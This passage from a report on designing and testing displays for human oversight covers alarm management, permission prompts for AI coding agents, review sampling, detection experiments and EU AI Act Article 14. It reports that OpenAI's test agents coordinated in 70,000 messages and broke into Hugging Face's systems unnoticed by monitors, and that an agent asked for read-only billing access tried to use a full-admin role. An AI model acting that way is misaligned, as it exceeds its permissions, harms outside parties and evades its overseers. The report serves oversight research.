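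| Grouping | Show one "pump A lost power" alarm in place of the 12 that follow from it | An unrelated fault among the 12 |
| Suppression by state | Turn off the low-flow alarm while the pump is out of service | A fault that occurs while the software has the wrong state |
| Shelving | Let the operator silence a known nuisance for an hour | Anything new that would trigger the same alarm |
| Priority | Put alarms with severe and imminent consequences first | A slow problem at the bottom of the list |

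Suppressing alarms based on the system's state needs particular care because the recorded state can be wrong. The control system at Milford Haven had the wrong position for a valve, and a rule that relied on such a reading could silence the alarms that would reveal the mistake. The software should determine the state from measurements and show how many alarms it is suppressing. Shelved alarms should come back automatically, because the person who silenced one may no longer be on shift.

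Alarm priorities are useful only if few alarms have the highest one. An alarm's priority should depend on both how severe the harm would be and how much time is left to prevent it. A tank that will overflow in four minutes should come before one that will overflow in six hours, even if the second holds something more dangerous. The display can then mark the first tank in an abnormal-state colour without turning half the screen red.

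### Approval requests from AI agents

When an AI agent asks for permission to run a command, it interrupts someone and calls for a decision, much as an alarm does. Most requests concern harmless commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of permission requests. The high rate may reflect careless review, or at least 97 percent of the commands may be safe. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

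To measure how well people detect danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check. Its published counts imply the following results:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
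|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89 percent. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped only six more than the check alone. Testers rejected about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which fits older findings on rare targets and long watches.

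Anthropic sells the product and used these results to support a change in its default settings. Testers may also have been less careful than people working on their own code. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that the automated check is better than constant requests, but points out that it still misses 11 percent.

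Many users have silenced the permission requests. In June 2026, about 5 percent of active users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules that allowed nearly as much in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. This is much like shelving a nuisance alarm, except that the rules have no expiry time.

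People also change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

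Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but people interrupted for many reasons. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how many harmful actions people caught or missed.

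These findings support asking people for approval less often and giving them more information to judge each request. Software can allow actions that are easy to reverse, block those that break a known rule and ask about the rest. Each request should show what the user asked for alongside what the command would do. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. A prompt that read "Requested: read billing data. This command grants: control of the whole account" would be much harder to approve by reflex than the command alone.

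Claude Code goes back to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People therefore receive approval requests only when the run is already unusual, so the display should list the blocked actions beside the next request.

### How many systems one person can watch

Researchers who study people controlling several robots call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. They estimate it from two times. The neglect time $N$ is how long a system can safely run without attention, and the interaction time $I$ is how long the person must spend on it at each visit. Every system then needs $I$ minutes in each cycle of $N + I$ minutes, so the fan-out is

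$$F = \frac{N + I}{I}.$$

If each system can safely be neglected for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, $F = 12/3 = 4$. The overseer spends 3 minutes on one system and 9 on the other three, then returns to the first as its 9 minutes of safe neglect end.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- All the systems have the same neglect and interaction times, and none ever needs help early.
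- Switching takes no time. If the overseer needs 30 seconds to remember what each system was doing, the result is $12/3.5 \approx 3.4$, so only three systems are manageable.
- Three minutes is always enough to find a problem and deal with it.
- The systems don't interfere with one another.
- The overseer has no other work and takes no breaks.

With four systems, the overseer has no spare time. If one visit takes 6 minutes instead of 3, each of the other systems will wait 3 minutes beyond its safe limit. With three systems, the overseer has 3 spare minutes in every cycle, enough to absorb the delay. The formula's answer is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

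The neglect time of an AI agent is especially hard to estimate because an agent may read files harmlessly for an hour and then delete them in a second. If it could do this at any moment, its safe neglect time is close to zero, and one person can watch only one agent. A designer can lengthen this time by making the agent pause before irreversible actions, so that an overseer's absence delays the work but doesn't lead to lost data. People seem to check complicated work less closely. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones.

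Agents that work on the same project can also interfere with each other. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a display for this situation. It cites earlier work in which the effort of directing a group of robots grew at least in proportion to the number of robots. In OrchVis, one agent divides the user's request into goals and assigns them to other agents. The user sees the status of each goal and a warning when two goals conflict, for example when a flight leaves during an evening show. Details stay hidden until the user asks for them.

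Showing the user one status for each goal instead of one log for each agent could reduce interaction time. But no user study has tested this proposal, and the coordinating agent can make mistakes in its summaries. A conflict between a flight and a show is easy to check because both have times, but two agents that make different assumptions about a customer may conflict without triggering any warning.

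### Choosing which runs to read

A company may have far more finished runs than anyone can read. Suppose there are 10,000 runs, 10 of them harmful, and the overseer has time to read 100.

Software can rank the runs by how suspicious they look and show the top 100. If it separates harmful from harmless runs as well as the detector in the first example, the list will contain about nine of the ten harmful runs. But if five of the ten involve a kind of harm that the detector doesn't recognise, the list will contain about five, and a person reading it won't be able to tell that the others are missing.

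The score used for ranking also needs care. OrchVis gives each goal the score

$$S = \frac{\text{hard requirements met}}{\text{all hard requirements}} + \lambda\,\frac{\text{preferences met}}{\text{all preferences}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight given to preferences. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. A result that meets 9 of 10 hard requirements and every preference scores 1.4, while one that meets all 10 requirements and no preferences scores 1.0. A list sorted by this score would put the result that broke a requirement in the better position. OrchVis also reports whether each goal was achieved, and a display should sort by that first.

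Random sampling doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what looks suspicious, but it is poor at finding rare problems. A random 100 of the 10,000 runs has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of the ten harmful ones. For a 95 percent chance, the overseer would have to read about 2,600. If all 100 are sound, as many as 3 percent of all runs, or 300, could still be harmful (at 95 percent confidence). Sampling is much better at revealing common problems that nobody thought to look for. A fault in 5 percent of runs would almost certainly appear in the 100.

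The unit of sampling also affects the result. Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its customers' use of Claude, and notes that this overrepresents work with many successive calls. Each sampled call is a hundred times as likely to come from a given run of 400 calls as from a given run of 4. An overseer who wants to know how many runs go wrong should therefore sample whole runs rather than individual calls.

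Clustering groups similar actions so that the overseer can look at a few examples from each group. In the same study, Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and software grouped the calls and averaged the ratings. An average can hide a few dangerous actions. A group with 990 actions rated 1 and 10 actions rated 10 has an average of 1.09, so the display should also show the highest rating in each group. Anthropic left out groups with too few calls or customers, which is sensible for describing ordinary use but would remove many of the cases that an overseer most needs to see.

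Small percentages can also mislead at this scale. The 0.8 percent of calls that appeared irreversible amounted to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the underlying data, and many of the riskiest groups may have come from tests. An overseer who can open the original runs should check some of the automated ratings by hand.

Machine-written summaries save the most reading, but they can also leave out the most. If a model summarises each run, then each team's runs, then the whole day, details may be lost at every stage. If each stage keeps an unusual detail 80 percent of the time, the chance that the detail remains after all three is $0.8^3$, or about 51 percent. Each claim in a summary should link to the runs that support it, and separate software should count actions such as payments made or files deleted.

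| Method | Most useful for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by suspicion | Rare problems of a known kind | Problems that the detector doesn't recognise |
| Random sampling | Estimating how common problems are | Nearly all rare problems |
| Clustering | Seeing the range of activity | Small groups, and exceptions within large ones |
| Machine-written summaries | A quick overview | Whatever the model left out or misread |

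An overseer with time to review 100 runs could take 70 from the top of the ranking, 20 at random and 10 from the smallest or strangest clusters. This split is a guess, and the overseer should adjust it as results come in. If the random runs keep revealing problems that the ranking placed low, the detector needs improvement.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another from 7 to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged 70,000 messages and that OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts.

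One person would need about 194 hours to read all of the roughly 70,000 messages at 10 seconds each. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Even if all three had read transcripts for eight hours on each of those days, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The Record reports that the company's security team tried to use leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked part of the work. A team that plans to rely on machine-written summaries in an emergency should test beforehand whether the model will accept such material.

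The evidence existed long before anyone put it together. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some unauthorised activity by agents.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a test run, and the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, another alarm followed the failure of an internal service. Responders found signs of unauthorised access and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.
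- Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a new alarm led OpenAI to investigate another test run. Nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

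OpenAI therefore made the connection a week after the intrusion ended, and 23 days after the alarm of 27 June. That alarm pointed people to the right activity, but they judged the activity tolerable. OpenAI says its leaders for incident detection and response did not see the significance of the agents' communication in early July. A display that put the May observation and the June alarm beside the 5 July alarm would have given them a better chance of recognizing it. The pattern looks clearer in hindsight, partly because a timeline like this leaves out the harmless alarms that staff handled in the same weeks.

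Another weakness was that OpenAI's existing software for monitoring its models' written reasoning mainly covered internal programming work, not research runs such as these tests. The company has since expanded this monitoring and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That claim is based on the company's own test on a case it already understood, and the test doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

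OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something concerning. If the teams on call can't prove within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run. The rule would be hard to follow with a detector like the one in the first example, because staff would have to disprove about 100 false alarms a day, each within half an hour.

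## Testing whether overseers detect problems

OpenAI tried out its expanded monitoring on an incident it already understood. A test of whether overseers notice problems must be stricter. The testers must know which cases contain a problem and hide this from the overseers.

### Setting up the test

A fair test takes seven steps:

1. Collect real faults from incident records and create others deliberately. A created fault, or seeded fault, might be a leak added to a plant simulation or a false sentence in an agent's summary. Records alone aren't enough, because they contain only the faults that somebody eventually noticed.
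2. Include kinds of fault that the designers did not plan for. People who haven't seen the display should invent these, and the designers should not learn about them until the design is final.
3. Add sound cases that look suspicious.
4. Recruit people with the same training and experience as the real overseers. Let them practise with the new display until they stop improving, or the familiar one will have an unfair advantage.
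5. Keep problems rare, and don't tell participants which kinds to expect or how many. The first DURESS experiment withheld the same information.
6. Run each session long enough for attention to decline, and give participants the other work that overseers normally do. An hour is a sensible minimum, because much of the decline comes in the first half hour. Some faults should appear early and some late.
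7. Compare the new display with the existing one and with no display at all.

In the no-display condition, people see only what they would have anyway, such as the agent's finished answer. If they catch 60 percent of wrong answers in that condition and 62 percent with the new display, the display adds very little. Each fault should appear equally often in each condition, so that no display gets more of the easy faults.

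Testers should report planned and unplanned kinds of fault separately. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a test that makes this possible, using 128 images of bags, 64 of which contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or another prohibited item. Half of the items came from the airport's own training system and half were new. A screener who had only memorised the training images would do well on those items and badly on the new ones. But since half of the bags contained a threat, the test can't show how many threats people would catch when threats are rare.

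### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Share detected | Problems that people reported, divided by all problems | Counting vague unease as a detection |
| Time to detection | Time from the first evidence on the screen to the report | Averaging only the faults that people caught |
| Correct diagnosis | Share of problems for which people named the right cause | Assuming that people who notice a fault also understand it |
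| False alarms | Reports of a problem in sound cases, divided by all sound cases | Testing only cases that contain a fault |
| Confidence when wrong | Average confidence in missed problems and false alarms | Averaging confidence over all answers |

Average detection times can favour the worse display because they leave out missed faults. Suppose people using one display catch five easy faults in 20 seconds each and miss five hard ones. With another display, they catch the easy faults just as fast and the hard ones in 200 seconds each. The second display's average is 110 seconds, compared with 20 for the first. A better measure is the share of faults that people catch while there is still time to act.

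Confidence matters because an unsure overseer may ask a colleague, while a confident one moves on. In the 2026 study of agent traces, people who missed an error were more confident with the checklist than with the ordinary trace.

Ratings of preference and ease of use can't replace these measures, because people don't know what they have missed. To someone who overlooks three leaks, the session seems uneventful, and they may well describe the display as clear and easy to use. Ratings can still help explain why people avoid a display or find it tiring.

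### Separating sensitivity from willingness to report

Suppose people catch 80 percent of problems with display A and raise false alarms in 20 percent of sound cases. With display B, they catch 65 percent and raise false alarms in 5 percent. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell problems from sound cases (sensitivity, or $d'$) from how much evidence they want before they report one (the criterion, $c$). If $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

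$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.8)$ is 0.84.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0 |
| Display B | 65% | 5% | 0.39 + 1.64 = 2.03 | 0.63 |

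People distinguish problems from sound cases better with display B, but they catch fewer problems because they demand more evidence before reporting one, as the positive criterion shows.

Which display to install depends on the cost of a miss. Let $p$ be the base rate, $C_M$ the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. A has 15 percentage points fewer misses and 15 points more false alarms, so it is cheaper when

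$$0.15\,p\,C_M > 0.15\,(1-p)\,C_F, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{C_M}{C_F} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At a base rate of 1 percent, a miss has to cost more than 99 times as much as a false alarm before A is the better choice. The table gives the total cost of misses and false alarms in 1,000 cases if a false alarm costs £50:

| Cost of one miss | Display A | Display B | Display B, if people report as readily as with A |
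|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £10,900 | £4,200 | £10,500 |
| £5,000 | £19,900 | £20,000 | £15,800 |
| £50,000 | £109,900 | £177,500 | £68,500 |

The last column assumes that people using B accept a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. With a $d'$ of 2.03, they would then catch 88 percent of problems, more than with A. So if misses are very harmful, the best option may be to install B and persuade people to report on weaker evidence. The calculation assumes that the evidence in sound and faulty cases follows bell curves of equal width, and that people can change their habits. The testers should therefore repeat the test with the new instructions before anyone relies on the calculation.

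### Why the faults in a test have to be rare

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a search with rare targets and one in which about half the cases had a target. When targets were rare, the criterion (how much evidence people required before reporting a target) rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not change significantly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes a similar pattern in research on baggage screening, where hits and false alarms both fall as targets become rarer.

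A test with frequent faults can give a reasonable estimate of sensitivity but a very misleading hit rate. With a $d'$ of 2.03 and a criterion of 0, people would catch 84 percent of problems. If faults became rare and people's criterion rose to 0.63 as a result, they would catch 65 percent with the same display. A cheap early test with many faults can help designers choose between drafts, but it can't show how many problems overseers will catch at work.

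The shift was also larger in studies that gave feedback after every case, so a test should give participants the same feedback that overseers get on the job.

The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean that journals were less likely to publish small studies with weak results. Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons because the others lacked the necessary data. In most of the studies, targets appeared in 2 to 5 percent of cases, and few studies used rates below 1 percent. All the participants were also searching for a target, whereas an overseer may not know what the problem looks like.

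### How many faults a test needs

A test in which people miss nothing can still leave a lot of doubt. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent faults is $(1-m)^n$. For 60 faults and a miss rate of 4.9 percent, that chance is

$$(1 - 0.049)^{60} \approx 0.05.$$

If overseers catch all 60 faults in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 10 faults and no misses, the limit is 26 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 faults with no misses.

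If six people see ten faults each, the 60 results are not independent, because a careless person is likely to miss several. A common correction divides the number of faults by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of faults per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's results. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the 60 faults provide about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the true miss rate could be as high as 13 percent. Testing with 60 copies of the same leak would be no better, since the results would reveal almost nothing about other faults.

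Comparing two displays takes more testing than evaluating one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between hit rates of 80 and 65 percent, testers need about 135 independent faults with each display. If 1 percent of cases contain a fault, each display requires 13,500 cases. A person who can review 400 cases in a session will see about four faults, so the test needs at least 34 people per display. This expense explains why so many studies use frequent faults or too few of them.

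A small number of faults also distorts $d'$. If someone catches every fault, $d'$ can't be calculated because $z(1)$ is infinite. Caruso and colleagues used a standard fix that replaces a perfect score with $1 - 1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of faults. A person who catches 4 out of 4 then scores 87.5 percent, and one who catches 50 out of 50 scores 99 percent. Their $z$ values are 1.15 and 2.33, and they differ only because the second test had more faults. Testers should therefore publish the raw counts as well.

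### Freezing the screen to ask questions

Detection scores don't explain why someone missed a fault. An overseer may not have looked at the tank's level, or may have seen it without realising that it was wrong. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the engineer Mica Endsley, is a way to find out. Testers stop a simulation at moments that participants can't predict, blank the screens and ask a few questions. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. For the leaking tank, they could ask:

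| What the question tests | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How fast is the level rising? | About 30 millimetres a minute |
| Understanding | Is the tank gaining as much water as the flow meters suggest? | No, 1 litre a second is missing |
| Prediction | How much higher will the level be in ten minutes if nothing changes? | About 300 millimetres |

Someone who answers only the first question correctly has seen the reading but not recognized the problem, so showing the number in larger type won't help.

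*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier systematic reviews of such methods across different fields. SAGAT has the most extensive evidence of validity among them, but it is awkward to use, and it has several limits:

- It needs a simulator or a recording, because nobody can freeze a working plant.
- It tests memory. Someone who knows exactly where to find a value may not bother to remember it.
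- The questions reveal what the testers consider important, so participants may watch those values more closely afterwards. Detection should be tested in separate sessions without freezes.
- Testers have to write the questions beforehand, which makes it hard to cover faults that nobody foresaw.
- People can understand a situation and still not act on it.

Salmon's *Situation awareness measurement* reviewed the existing methods for military command and control and concluded that no valid and reliable technique had yet been designed for that setting. Researchers would also have to check whether SAGAT works for people who oversee AI agents. SAGAT is most useful for learning how to improve a display after detection scores have shown that it needs improving.

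### Seeding faults in live work

A laboratory test shows how well people can detect problems on one day, but airports measure screeners' detection continuously with threat image projection. This method inserts images of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real passengers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that many countries require the method. Screeners who report an inserted threat learn immediately that it was fictional. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score is too low must take more training.

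Seeding may also improve detection. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of 250 ordinary screens. Adding 50 screens with known targets and feedback raised the hit rate on the ordinary ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. Spreading out the extra screens worked about as well as presenting them in one block that also included screens without a target. Further experiments in the same paper suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone, and that it depended on the seeded targets closely resembling the real ones.

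This resemblance is a serious problem for an overseer of AI agents. Seeding many duplicate payments could make people better at noticing duplicate payments without helping them notice a false summary. The seeding was also heavy, raising the share of screens with a target from 10 to 25 percent. An overseer who reviews 1,000 runs would need to add 200 fake runs to match that increase.

Other evidence is less favourable to seeding, which means inserting cases with known answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve detection of rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which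 two people check each case. Seeding is therefore easier to justify as a way to measure detection than as a way to improve it.

If people can recognise the fake threats or faults used to test them, their detection scores will be too high. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, researchers interviewed screeners and had them rate 600 images for visible signs of editing and for implausible scenes, such as a threat placed where no terrorist would put it. For an AI agent, a seeded fault should look the same as a real log entry, and software must prevent the harmful action from running. The overseer should learn that the fault was planted straight after responding, before anyone stops a real service because of it.

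### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require effective oversight of some AI systems, so assessors will need to judge whether a display supports it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Many AI agents fall outside the high-risk class. But according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from that class, and linked agents serving a high-risk purpose count as one system.

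The Article lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A display test could check some of these demands much better than others:

| What overseers must be able to do | What a test could verify |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations | Partly: whether they can predict which cases it will get wrong |
| Monitor it and detect anomalies | Yes, for the kinds of fault in the test: hits, false alarms and time to detection |
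| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system | Partly: how often they accept wrong outputs, compared with right ones |
| Interpret its output correctly | Yes: questions with known answers |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Partly: whether they do so when it is wrong, but not whether their employer would let them |
| Stop it safely | Yes: whether they stop it in time, and whether it reaches a safe state |

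Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act requires that people be able to "remain aware" of it, which is weaker than requiring them to resist it. A person could pass a questionnaire about automation bias and then accept every wrong answer the system gives, so an assessor should measure which answers people accept.

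No display test can verify the Article's wider aim of minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that fairness has several definitions that can't all hold at once, so testers may not agree on which outputs are wrong. They compare checklists and experiments as ways of checking compliance. A checklist is cheap, but it can confirm that a stop button exists without showing that anyone would notice when to press it. Experiments measure whether oversight works, but they are expensive and their results may not apply elsewhere. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result.

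Companies have time to prepare because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists a European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, and an international one, ISO/IEC 42105, as still in development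 in July.

The German standards body, DIN, published the European draft on human oversight in August and took comments until 7 October 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has sections on continuous monitoring, on intervention after an alert and on reviewing results afterwards, and one headed "Testing for automation bias". CEN and CENELEC (2025) temporarily allow an AI standard to skip the formal vote if its draft gets a positive result in the public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. If the human oversight draft takes this route, any weakness in its section on testing could remain in the first published standard, so assessors shouldn't wait for the standard to define a good test.

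### A checklist for an assessor

An assessor who receives a claim that a display supports effective oversight can ask for the following:

1. Results for the new display, the existing one and no display, using the same set of faults.
2. The list of faults, who chose them and when the designers first saw them, with separate results for kinds the designers had not planned for.
3. The participants' training and experience, and how long they practised with each display.
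4. The share of cases with a fault and the feedback participants received, compared with the real job.
5. The length of the sessions, the other work participants had to do, and the hit rates early and late in a session.
6. Raw counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences for each person.
7. The sensitivity and criterion for each display, and the assumed costs of a miss and a false alarm.
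8. The share of faults that people caught in time to prevent harm, and the share they diagnosed correctly.
9. People's confidence in the problems they missed.
10. The highest miss rate that the results still allow, adjusted for people who saw several faults.
11. Results for cases in which the display itself was wrong, such as a frozen sensor or a false report by an agent.
12. A plan to repeat the test after changes to the model, its tools or the staff, and to seed faults in live work if that is safe.
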